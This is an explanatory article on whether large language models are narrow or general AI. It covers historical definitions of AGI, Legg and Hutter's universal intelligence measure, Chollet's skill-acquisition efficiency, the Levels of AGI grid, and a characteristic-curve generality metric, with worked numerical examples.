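# Where Large Language Models Sit Between Narrow AI and General Intelligence

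## What do "narrow" and "general" mean when applied to AI?

Researchers call an artificial intelligence (AI) system narrow if it works only on a fixed task or a small family of tasks, and more general the wider the range of tasks it can handle. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, handle a very wide range, and many writers conclude that they are far more general than all earlier AI. The philosopher David Chalmers (2023), for example, writes in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* that almost all AI systems before LLMs were specialists that played games or classified images and were "usually good at just one sort of thing".

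To see what the claim amounts to, suppose that someone puts the same five requests to a Go engine, an LLM and an ordinary adult:

- choose a move in this Go position;
- explain what a clause in a tenancy agreement obliges the tenant to do;
- write a short program that renames a folder of photographs by date;
- suggest a dinner from the six things left in the fridge;
- learn a card game that somebody invented this morning, and play a round of it.

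The engine in this example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes in *AGI versus broad shallow intelligence* as a system that played Go but did little else. It will answer the Go request superbly, but it can't receive the other four because its input is a board position and its output is a move. The LLM will produce some answer to all five, though its Go move will probably be much worse than AlphaGo's. The adult will manage the tenancy clause, the dinner and the card game, but may need weeks of study to produce a decent Go move or program.

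A machine can be impressive at one task and incapable of another, so the gap between the engine and the other two doesn't mean the engine is stupid. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), gives the examples of a self-driving car, which could not submit a valid chess move if someone held a board up to its camera, and the best chess program, which could not find its way to city hall.

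The list favors the LLM because all five requests can be handled in text. If the requests were instead "carry this sofa upstairs" and "stop the baby crying", an LLM on its own would look much narrower. Any statement about breadth depends on a task distribution, which is the set of tasks someone chose to count and the weight they gave to each.

### What a large language model is

Chalmers defines a language model as a system that assigns probabilities to sequences of text and uses them to generate new text. Given the words "The kettle has boiled, so I'll make the", a good model assigns a high probability to "tea", a lower one to "coffee" and a tiny one to "parliament". Software picks a continuation, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this a few hundred times to produce a page.

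The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by running the network over enormous amounts of text and repeatedly making small adjustments so that the piece of text that actually came next gets a higher probability. They then usually train the model further to follow instructions, work through problems in steps and use tools such as a search engine.

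The basic procedure isn't specific to tenancy law or cooking. The most likely explanation for the breadth is that the training text covers both, along with most other things people write about, and that a new kind of request needs no new input channel as long as someone can put it into words. Chalmers contrasts Gato, which DeepMind built for generality and trained on dozens of different domains, with OpenAI's GPT-3, a plain language model from 2020 that already showed what he calls significant signs of generality without such training.

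The AI products people use today combine a model with a harness, the software that manages the model's memory, tools and actions. This makes it harder to say what the model itself can do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, recommends testing the whole system. It acknowledges that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the harness, which is awkward because we wouldn't say a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

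### Three meanings of "general"

People who call an AI system general may mean the range of tasks the finished system can perform. The five requests test this range. A tester gives the system tasks without changing it and counts the kinds it can do.

"Narrow" and "general" may instead describe the range of tasks that a system could learn. A newborn child can perform almost no tasks but can learn almost anything that people do, so this range can be much wider than the range of tasks a system can already perform. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, the AI developer Peter Voss equates generality with adaptability and describes a continuum from hard-coded responses that never change, through the flexibility of an animal such as a dog, to human learning. Wang and Goertzel include both performance and learning in their definition in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on the field's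 foundations. They define general intelligence as a general-purpose capability that is not restricted to a narrow collection of problems and that includes the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas.

The terms may also describe the range of problems to which engineers can apply one method. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, lists "methods for finding solutions that are independent of the problem domain" as one of several kinds of generality. His leading example is the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleagues proposed in 1957. The program treated a problem as transforming one expression into another by permitted rules, and it broke each goal into subgoals. McCarthy credits it as the first system to separate this way of handling goals from any particular subject. He also judges that it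 failed as a general problem solver, because most problems don't take that form and most of the knowledge needed to solve them doesn't fit into such rules.

MYCIN, a medical program that McCarthy also discusses, shows that a general method can produce a program with a narrow range of performance and almost no ability to learn. It was a production system, a type of program that applies the same goal-seeking mechanism to any subject once a programmer has supplied the rules. MYCIN used symptoms and laboratory results to infer which bacterium was causing an illness, but its notation could not express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body. Most production systems also could not add to their own rules.

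McCarthy's most extreme case is a scheme by R. M. Friedberg, who represented behaviour as a computer program and had the machine learn by making random changes to the program. The representation was completely general, because a program can represent any behaviour, but the machine learned only to move a single bit from one memory cell to another.

The claim about LLMs concerns the tasks that finished systems perform. Evidence about what LLMs could learn, or about how many fields can use the same kind of neural network, is relevant to other questions, but writers on both sides of the argument mix these questions together.

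### Where the words come from

Complaints about narrowness are almost as old as AI. McCarthy chose generality as the subject of his 1971 Turing Award lecture, but he couldn't get his thoughts into satisfactory written form and eventually published only a postscript, written in 1986. In it, he wrote that it had been obvious in 1958 that AI programs "suffered from a lack of generality", and that it was still obvious. A small addition to the idea of a program often required a complete rewrite. Nobody knew how to build a database of common sense (how objects move, what people know about their families, how buying and selling work) that any program could use.

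McCarthy hoped to write such knowledge down in formal logic. He added that he might be discouraged if people pursuing nonlogical approaches had significant success in achieving generality. No one had done so by 1986. LLMs are a nonlogical approach, and they come much closer to that kind of success than anything he was considering at the time.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) first appeared in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. Gubrud defined advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could do almost any industrial or military job that had until then needed a human mind. He said they did not have to be conscious, as long as they could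 replace human brains in this work.

Gubrud's paper had little influence on the vocabulary of AI researchers. According to Burnell and colleagues, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001 for a book that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was preparing. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) recalls a discussion among several of the book's contributors and says the name appealed partly because it echoed "general intelligence" in psychology, the factor that supposedly underlies IQ scores.

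The lasting contrast between narrow and general AI comes from the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, where Pennachin and Goertzel described most of the field as "narrow AI", programs that show intelligence in one specialised area such as chess or medical diagnosis. AGI would solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains and would control itself autonomously, with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". They probably did not coin the term "narrow AI", since Goertzel (2007) believed that he had picked it up from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Kurzweil describes narrow AI as performing a specific function at human levels or better, so "narrow" in this usage does not mean weak.

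These definitions set different standards. Gubrud measures a machine against the whole of human work, while Pennachin and Goertzel contrast it with specialised systems and also require autonomy, which has little to do with breadth. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop, uses "strict AGI" for a system whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's, and "general" in a looser sense that only contrasts with "narrow". A system could therefore be well beyond narrow and still fall short of AGI in the sense of roughly human breadth and proficiency. Whether current models have got that far is a separate dispute.

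### Degrees of generality

The people who popularised the terms "narrow" and "general" treated generality as a spectrum. Goertzel holds that real systems show varying degrees of limited generality, that arbitrarily general intelligence is probably impossible with realistic resources, and that people are unlikely to have reached the maximum even for the environment in which they evolved. In an earlier chapter, he and Pennachin wrote that "human intelligence is not all that general". They point out that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. People can in principle work on almost anything, but outside the domains for which evolution equipped them they rely on slow aids such as mathematics and computer programming. Human intelligence is therefore a reference point somewhere below the top of the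 spectrum.

Writing about the models of mid-2023, Goertzel calls LLMs narrow AIs whose narrowness is hard to notice because their scope is broad compared with any individual human mind. He prefers the term "closed-scope" because the models can do a large share of what people have already put on the Internet but, he argues, cannot generalise to contexts qualitatively very different from it. He concludes that human intelligence must be more open-ended, because many tasks now on the Internet were beyond anyone a hundred years ago.

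That argument compares one trained model with a century of work by all of humanity, and few individuals would pass the same test. It may also be out of date, because how far models generalise is an empirical question and the models have changed. The distinction behind it is still useful, since an LLM can perform a wider range of tasks than any single person and yet fall behind people in the range it can learn from modest experience. *Large language models are general but not that general*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues the latter point. It says that a typical person has read far less text than a frontier model and practised far less on computer tasks, yet can generalise to a far wider range of them.

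### Breadth is not ability

Generality, or breadth, is how evenly a system's success covers a wide range of tasks. Capability is how difficult the tasks it can do are, regardless of their range. In everyday speech, people call AI "powerful" without distinguishing between the two.

On a test with ten subjects and ten questions in each, running from very easy to very hard, two very different AI systems could both score 10 out of 100. One is a savant that answers every question in one subject and none in the other nine. The other is a weak but versatile assistant that answers only the easiest question in each subject. The savant can do something extremely difficult but has almost no breadth, while the assistant does equally well in every subject but can't do anything difficult. Because their scores hide this difference in breadth, placing systems on a narrow-to-general spectrum takes more than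 an average score.

Real systems come close to both types. AlphaGo is a savant. Marcus calls the other type "broad, shallow intelligence", a label he applied to the LLMs of 2025 because they could attempt many kinds of problem but their answers were unreliable. The depth of such systems changes with each generation, so his examples of blunders are poor evidence about current models, but his label still distinguishes breadth from depth. Researchers at Google DeepMind made the same distinction in a scale they proposed in 2023. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the scale grades systems on six levels from "No AI" to "Superhuman" and separately classifies them as narrow or general.

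A striking result in one field is therefore weak evidence of breadth. A model that advances from school algebra to research mathematics has become more capable, but it has become more general only if it also succeeds at more kinds of task or performs more evenly across them.

### Two distances

LLMs can be far more general than chess programs, expert systems and image classifiers without being close to people in generality, though listeners often take the first claim to imply the second. Chalmers says in the same passage that LLMs are far more general than earlier AI and that their generality is not yet at the level of human intelligence. Both can be true, because a system could handle a thousand times as many kinds of task as AlphaGo and still cover only a small fraction of what an adult does in a week.

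Measuring how far new AI systems are from earlier ones requires testing both on the same tasks. Most of the earlier systems will be unable to attempt them, as AlphaGo was with the tenancy agreement, so the size of the gap will depend heavily on which tasks are chosen. Measuring how far the new systems are from people requires a human baseline, which comparisons with earlier AI can't provide. This baseline consists of the scores of a specified group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working from the same instructions and with the same access to tools as the machine.

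## How could a spectrum from narrow to general be built?

Ranking AI systems from narrow to general requires deciding which tasks count, how to weight them, how to score success, and whether to test what a system can already do or how well it learns. These decisions can change who comes first. Suppose an examiner marks an LLM and an ordinary adult out of ten on the five earlier requests (the Go move, the tenancy clause, the program, the dinner and the new card game). The LLM gets 2, 9, 9, 8 and 5, for a total of 33, and the adult gets 1, 6, 1, 8 and 9, for a total of 25. An examiner who cares mostly about home life might count the dinner and the card game five times each, and then the adult wins by 93 to 85. One who counts only answers worth six or more gets a tie at three each. One who wants to measure learning can use only the card game, which the adult wins by 9 to 5, because it is the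 only request nobody could have prepared for.

The proposals for a general scale differ mainly in how they make these decisions, and none of them avoids making them.

### Counting every possible task

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. They wrote a formula for the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

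In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or exam can take this form. The agent isn't told the rules and has to work out the task from the rewards, so its score reflects both skill and learning.

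The universal intelligence of an agent is the sum, over all environments μ in a set E, of a weight times a reward:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action.
- μ (mu) is one environment.
- E contains every environment that a computer program can describe, provided that its rewards never add up to more than 1.
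- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments in E, so Legg and Hutter can't give them all the same weight. They halve an environment's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it, which makes simple environments dominate the sum. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. IQ tests reward people for following it. An intelligent person continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

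How simple an environment is in this sense doesn't determine how easy it is. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with a very complicated structure, and therefore a high K, that gives every agent the full reward whatever it does.

A toy version with three environments and made-up numbers shows how the sum works. In the first environment, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the agent gets a reward only when it presses a different button from last time. The third is chess. One agent is a crude learner that records which actions have earned rewards, and the other is a chess engine.

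| Environment | K (bits) | Weight, 2^(−K) | Learner's expected reward | Chess engine's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button always pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Alternating buttons pays | 5 | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1024 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.5/32, or about 0.128, and the engine scores 1/1024, or about 0.001. The learner therefore comes out roughly 130 times as intelligent as the engine, even though it can't play chess. The shortest program for real chess would be much longer than ten bits, so the engine's score would be even smaller.

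Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a simple record-keeping learner because it fails to exploit even trivial regularities outside chess. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. They are much less sure where to rank Kasparov himself. The human brain is quite specialised for processing input from the human senses, so they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. This is possible because their measure counts every computable environment, and most of those have nothing to do with anything people do.

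Nobody can calculate a real score, because K is not computable. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, one would have to run every shorter program and check that none produces the same result. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones. If someone finds a 500-bit program, K is at most 500, but a 300-bit program that has been running for a year might still turn out to produce the same result.

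Legg and Hutter accept this and say that they are offering a definition, which people can approximate with practical tests. They compare it with the definition of a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but statisticians can check for many, and they know from the definition what to look for. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the practical side in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and concede that building a test from the formula isn't straightforward.

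### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter fix the language by choosing a reference machine, a universal computer that runs the programs. They argue that the choice hardly affects K. Any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to K, and that length is the same for every environment.

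The choice matters a great deal in the toy case. Suppose a second machine has chess built in, so the one-bit program "0" produces chess, and every program from the first machine still works with a "1" in front of it. K is now 1 for chess, 4 for the paying button and 6 for the alternating buttons. The engine scores 1/2 and the learner scores 0.9/16 + 0.5/64, or about 0.064, so the engine is now nearly eight times as intelligent as the learner. No value of K has changed by more than nine bits, but K is an exponent in the formula, so the nine-bit drop for chess multiplies its weight by 512.

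*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that the problem is general. Hutter had helped invent the measure. The paper's main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment compatible with its experience so far, weights each one by 2^(−K), and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI gets the highest possible universal intelligence if it uses the same reference machine as the test, but it can do terribly if it uses a different one.

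In their proof, Leike and Hutter suppose that AIXI's first action would be to press the left button. They describe an environment in which pressing left first leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. They then give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so AIXI scores at most 0.001 and an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999.

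The same kind of trick can give a bad agent a high score. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights brings its score as close as one likes to the top of the scale. For the agent that does nothing, the weights favor an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts, then gives zero reward forever. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

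Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily universal machines imitate each other, but the calculation had no solution. One could instead allow only machines that have short translation programs to and from a standard machine, but somebody would have to choose the standard.

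Most people would rightly reject the machine with chess built in, because chess doesn't deserve half the marks in a test of general ability. But this is a judgement about which tasks matter, the kind of judgement that the formula's weights were meant to replace. Even if everyone agreed on a machine, people could still dispute the preference for simple environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

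### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that measuring skill, on however many tasks, is the wrong way to find out how intelligent a system is, because developers can raise its skill without making it any better at dealing with something new. They can build knowledge of the task into the program or train the system on an enormous number of examples. Chollet says that with unlimited prior knowledge or unlimited data, they can reach any level of skill.

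Chollet's main example is chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so when a person plays well, we can infer that she applied a general ability to learn. We can't infer this about a chess program, because its skill came from the intelligence of the researchers who wrote it, and the program may be unable to learn anything else. Chollet concludes that no particular skill demonstrates intelligence, except skill at acquiring new skills across a broad range of tasks.

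He therefore sorts systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle:

- *No generalisation.* The system never meets anything uncertain. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game is an example.
- *Local generalisation.* The system copes with new cases of a task it knows, as when an image classifier that has seen thousands of cats and dogs labels a new photograph.
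- *Broad generalisation.* The system handles a whole category of related tasks, including situations its developers did not foresee. A fully self-driving car would need this, and so would a domestic robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.
- *Extreme generalisation.* The system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything it has met before. Chollet's examples are humans and possibly some other animals.

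The number of tasks a system can do doesn't determine its place on this scale. A system could answer a million kinds of request and still show only local generalisation if every request closely resembled something in its training data. This makes LLMs hard to place, because they are trained on so much text that it's often unclear whether a task is new to them.

Chollet's definition of intelligence follows from the same idea. He calls it skill-acquisition efficiency, which means how much skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. His full formula averages over a chosen scope of tasks, and it includes weights for the tasks and for the possible courses of training. Apart from those weights, each task contributes

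generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much the test requires beyond what can be learned from the training problems. If the simplest solution to the training problems also solves the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

Suppose two systems learn the same invented card game to the same standard, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both. Each starts with 1 unit of relevant knowledge, in arbitrary units. The first needs 4 units of experience, so it scores 0.5/(1 + 4), or 0.1, on Chollet's measure. The second needs 499 units, so it scores 0.5/(1 + 499), or 0.001. The measure therefore rates the first as a hundred times as intelligent, although both now play equally well.

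The definition has some of the same problems as universal intelligence. Chollet measures difficulty, knowledge and experience with algorithmic information theory, which again relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute the exact values. He also has to choose the scope of tasks, and he explicitly chooses a human one. To allow fair comparisons in practice, he designed ARC, a set of puzzles meant to require only the kind of knowledge people are born with.

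How efficiently a system learns doesn't matter to every user. A tenant who wants a lease clause explained has no reason to mind how many documents the system read beforehand. Chollet accepts task performance as a good measure when that task is all we want from the system, but he objects to using it for systems that must handle situations nobody planned for. A scale of acquired skill and a scale of learning efficiency can therefore rank the same two systems in opposite orders, and both can be right.

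### Scales made of levels

Nobody can calculate either formula exactly, so other researchers use rough levels. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, arrange the "Levels of AGI", the Google DeepMind scale mentioned earlier, in a grid with rows for performance and columns for generality. They score a system by comparing it with people on cognitive tasks, preferably ones that people value in real life. They leave out physical work, although they say that the ability to do it would make a system more general. The tasks include learning, because a general system must be able to acquire new skills.

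| Level | Standard | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | Calculator software, compilers | Computing with people in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems such as SHRDLU (1971) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
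| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, IBM's Watson; the best LLMs on some tasks, such as short essays and simple code | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
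| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (which predicts protein structures), AlphaZero, Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

The placements date from September 2023, so the right-hand column is of little use for judging the models of 2026. Morris and colleagues call the placements approximate and say that firm ones would require a standard set of test tasks. LLMs appear in two cells because they wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still at the Emerging level at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

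The rating depends on the level a system reaches on most tasks, so a system can earn it despite large gaps. A system that matched the median skilled adult on 60% of cognitive tasks and failed the other 40% completely would seem to qualify as Competent AGI. The standard is also higher than it looks, because each task is judged against adults who already have the relevant skill. Programming, for example, is judged against programmers. Someone who has never learned to program, draft a contract or read a scan would fall below the median on many tasks, so most individual people might not count as Competent, depending on the task list.

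*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, credits the grid with making generality an explicit dimension. It objects that the step from percentiles to levels needs to be specified more fully and that there is no settled procedure for revising the levels. Burnell and colleagues, who proposed a successor to the grid in 2026, argue more broadly that existing attempts to measure progress toward AGI don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

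The grid's bigger weakness as a spectrum from narrow to general is that it has only two columns. Siri and Stockfish are both narrow, an LLM and a human being would both be general, and there is no column in between. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a third column, "Broad", for systems that handle diverse and complex tasks in several domains.

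Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, divide generality into five levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, these levels depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse those tasks are, and the pair criticised Morris and colleagues for making generality binary. Generality is one of their four dimensions, alongside autonomy, efficacy and the complexity of an agent's goals. They use all four to profile AlphaGo, a Waymo self-driving car, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. Separating generality from autonomy is useful because people easily mistake an autonomous system for a general one. For example, a Waymo car can cross a city without a human driver, but it can only drive.

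Levels rank systems but don't measure the distances between them. A system at the fourth level of generality is more general than one at the second, but that doesn't make it twice as general, and the step from level two to level three may be far larger than the step from three to four. A list of levels therefore can't establish that LLMs lie *far* from all earlier AI. Universal intelligence does give distances, but they depend on the choice of reference machine. In the toy case, changing the reference machine turned a 130-to-1 lead for the learner into an 8-to-1 lead for the chess engine.

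### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that evaluators should measure generality directly instead of trying to measure intelligence. The authors find three assumptions behind the usual tests of machine intelligence: generality, that a system should do well on a broad range of tasks; stability, that some fixed set of tasks can represent a system's ability; and realism, that a real property called intelligence lies behind the system's successes. They argue that evaluation needs only the assumption of generality.

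They illustrate this with three engineers who must each build a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo. The first engineer trains her robot on all three sports, and it learns to play them. The second decides that only handball and badminton matter, and his robot fails at polo. The third tries to give his robot a general "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports' demands are incompatible. So an engineer can pursue generality without believing in a fixed set of tasks or in a hidden ability.

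The example is weaker than it looks, because the first engineer had the complete list of sports from the start. If somebody adds tennis, her robot is in the same position as the second engineer's robot was with polo. Dhar and colleagues say that an evaluator only has to specify a "diverse and representative sample of tasks" each time and can change it as uses change. This is more flexible than a permanent list, but the evaluator still has to say what the sample is meant to represent.

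Dhar and colleagues compare LLMs' scores on ARC with their scores on LMArena, a test based on which answers people prefer. A model that does better on ARC doesn't necessarily do better on LMArena, which they take as a sign that intelligence tests fail to predict usefulness. The result suggests that the two tests measure different things. Neither necessarily measures generality, since producing answers that voters prefer is also a fairly specific skill.

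They make a better case for testing on many tasks. They show that averaging over n tasks reduces the error in the estimate by a factor of about √n, so a test with 100 tasks is roughly ten times as precise as a test with one. This assumes that the tester draws the tasks independently from the distribution of interest. But people who build benchmarks usually pick tasks that are easy to collect and mark, and a hundred tasks that resemble each other will improve precision by much less than a factor of ten.

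Dhar and colleagues are probably right that we can compare the breadth of LLMs and earlier AI without first settling what intelligence is. But they give two conflicting definitions of generality. The first is average performance over a distribution of tasks. By this definition, the savant and the weak assistant from the earlier ten-subject test are equally general, because both got 10 of 100 questions right. That isn't what people usually mean by the word.

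Dhar and colleagues later argue that an average is not enough, because it can give the same score to a system that fails only trivial tasks and one that fails only the hardest. Their second definition therefore uses the characteristic curve, a plot of a system's success rate against task difficulty. Following earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, they treat a system as more general the less its successes are spread along the scale of difficulty. The assistant now counts as more general than the savant, because its successes are all at the easy end while the savant's range from very easy to very hard. This is much closer to the ordinary meaning of breadth, but drawing the curve requires first working out how difficult each task is.

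## How can breadth be measured separately from ability?

The savant and the weak assistant in the ten-subject test had the same total, so a measure of breadth has to consider which questions a system gets right. Checking only how evenly a system scores across tasks can give the wrong answer, as Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) explain in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They compare two agents that both average 0.625 on six tasks. One gets something right on every task, so its scores hardly vary. The other fails two tasks completely, so it looks more specialised.

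But the comparison changes when the researchers sort the questions by difficulty. The agent that failed two tasks does consistently well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. The agent with the even scores gets everything in one subject area wrong, so it is as erratic on easy questions as on hard ones.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call an agent fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even a low one. They measure an agent's generality by how close it comes to this pattern.

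### From a characteristic curve to a score

The calculation starts with a difficulty, h, for every task. It then needs five quantities:

- ψ(h) (psi), the characteristic curve, is the proportion of tasks of difficulty h that the agent gets right.
- Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve, is the agent's capability. An agent that gets everything right up to difficulty 4 and nothing beyond it has a capability of 4.
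- M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh, the moment, is the same area with each success weighted by its difficulty. M/Ψ is the average difficulty of the agent's successes.
- S = √(2M − Ψ²), the spread, measures how far the curve departs from a clean drop from 100% to zero.
- 1/S is the agent's generality.

The formula gives a spread of zero for an agent that succeeds at every task up to difficulty Ψ and fails every harder one. Its successes are evenly spaced between 0 and Ψ, so their average difficulty is Ψ/2. M is then Ψ × Ψ/2, so 2M equals Ψ² and the spread is zero. No agent can have a lower spread, because its success rate on easy tasks can't exceed 100%. If an agent fails some easy tasks but succeeds at enough harder ones to keep the same capability, M rises, and so does the spread. The square root puts spread in the same units as difficulty.

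The result is awkward to use because a perfect pattern gives a generality of infinity, and a spread of 3 means something different on a scale from 0 to 10 than on one from 0 to 100. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore also define a normalised generality, γ (gamma), for scales that run from 0 to some maximum q. An agent with zero spread gets +1. An agent that does equally well at every difficulty has a flat curve and a squared spread of Ψ(q − Ψ), and it gets 0. An agent that solves only the hardest tasks has a squared spread twice as large and gets −1. They call agents with negative scores "abstruse".

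The printed formula for γ fails for every agent better than the flat one. It subtracts the flat agent's squared spread from the agent's own, divides by the difference between the worst-case squared spread and the flat agent's, takes the square root and reverses the sign. For agents better than the flat one, the number under the root is negative. The formula was probably meant to take the root of the absolute value and then restore the sign. Dropping the root would also give a range from −1 to +1 and rank agents in the same order, but the values in between would differ.

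### Four invented systems

Suppose a test covers ten equally important domains, each with tasks spread evenly from difficulty 0 to difficulty 10. A specialist solves every task in one domain and none in the others, so its curve is flat at 0.1. Its capability is 0.1 × 10 = 1, its moment is 0.1 × 50 = 5, and its spread is √(10 − 1) = 3. The table compares it with three other systems, using the signed root for γ.

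| System | What it solves | Average score | Ψ | M | S | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | One domain, at every difficulty | 10% | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Weak generalist | All ten domains up to difficulty 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Jagged system | Eight domains up to difficulty 6 | 48% | 4.8 | 14.4 | 2.4 | 0.88 |
| Person | All ten domains up to difficulty 4 | 40% | 4 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The jagged system has a higher average score and capability than the person, but it is less general because it fails easy tasks in two domains. The weak generalist is as general as the person, although it can do very little. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which introduced a forerunner of this metric, illustrates the same limitation with two agents, one perfect up to difficulty 5 and the other up to difficulty 2. Both have infinite generality, so only their capability distinguishes them.

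With both scores, we can distinguish kinds of progress that an average combines. Suppose the jagged system's developers improve it in the eight domains it already handles, so that it solves them up to difficulty 8. Its capability rises from 4.8 to 6.4, but its normalised generality falls from 0.88 to 0.75 because the two missing domains are now further behind the others. If the developers instead bring those two domains up to difficulty 6, capability rises to 6 and generality rises to 1. The average score rises in both cases, but slightly more when the system becomes less general (to 64%, against 60%).

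*CurveShift* (2026) proposes a similar separation for records of LLM progress, which usually reduce each model to one number. One number is enough if newer models improve by the same amount at every difficulty, because the whole curve of performance against difficulty then moves without changing shape. But if models released after September 2024 gained more on hard tasks than on easy ones, the curve's shape has changed too, and an average or a doubling time won't show that change.

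However, the metric doesn't distinguish the specialist from a system that gets a random tenth of the questions right in every domain. Both would have the same flat curve, and therefore the same capability, spread and generality. The metric shows that a system fails easy tasks, but not whether those failures are confined to nine particular domains or could occur in any of them. This matters for LLMs because a model that consistently fails spatial puzzles needs different precautions from one that makes occasional errors on easy tasks in every domain. To tell them apart, testers also have to look at the results for each domain separately.

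Small changes in the formula also have large effects. In the version that Dhar and colleagues print, spread measures how far an agent's successes lie from their average difficulty, so an agent with no gaps gets a larger spread as it becomes more capable. In the invented example, the person has a spread of 2.3 under this version and the weak generalist has 0.3, so the person counts as much less general. The specialist, at 2.9, even counts as more general than the jagged system, at 3.8.

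### What the metric found in people, animals and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried the metric on a wide variety of existing results, including some from letter series, puzzles in which the solver works out a missing letter from the pattern in the others. They measured difficulty with a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that also accounts for computing time. The 48 people who took the test had an average normalised generality of 0.45.

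Two of the 12 programs looked for arithmetic progressions and reached high capabilities, between 11 and 12. They were still less general than most of the people, because they solved difficult series that fitted their pattern and failed easy ones that didn't. MagicHaskeller, a program not designed for letter series, fell near the middle of the human range on both measures.

This is the savant's profile again, but within a single type of puzzle. A program could score 1 on letter series without being able to do anything else, so a person who scores 0.45 isn't 45% of the way to general intelligence.

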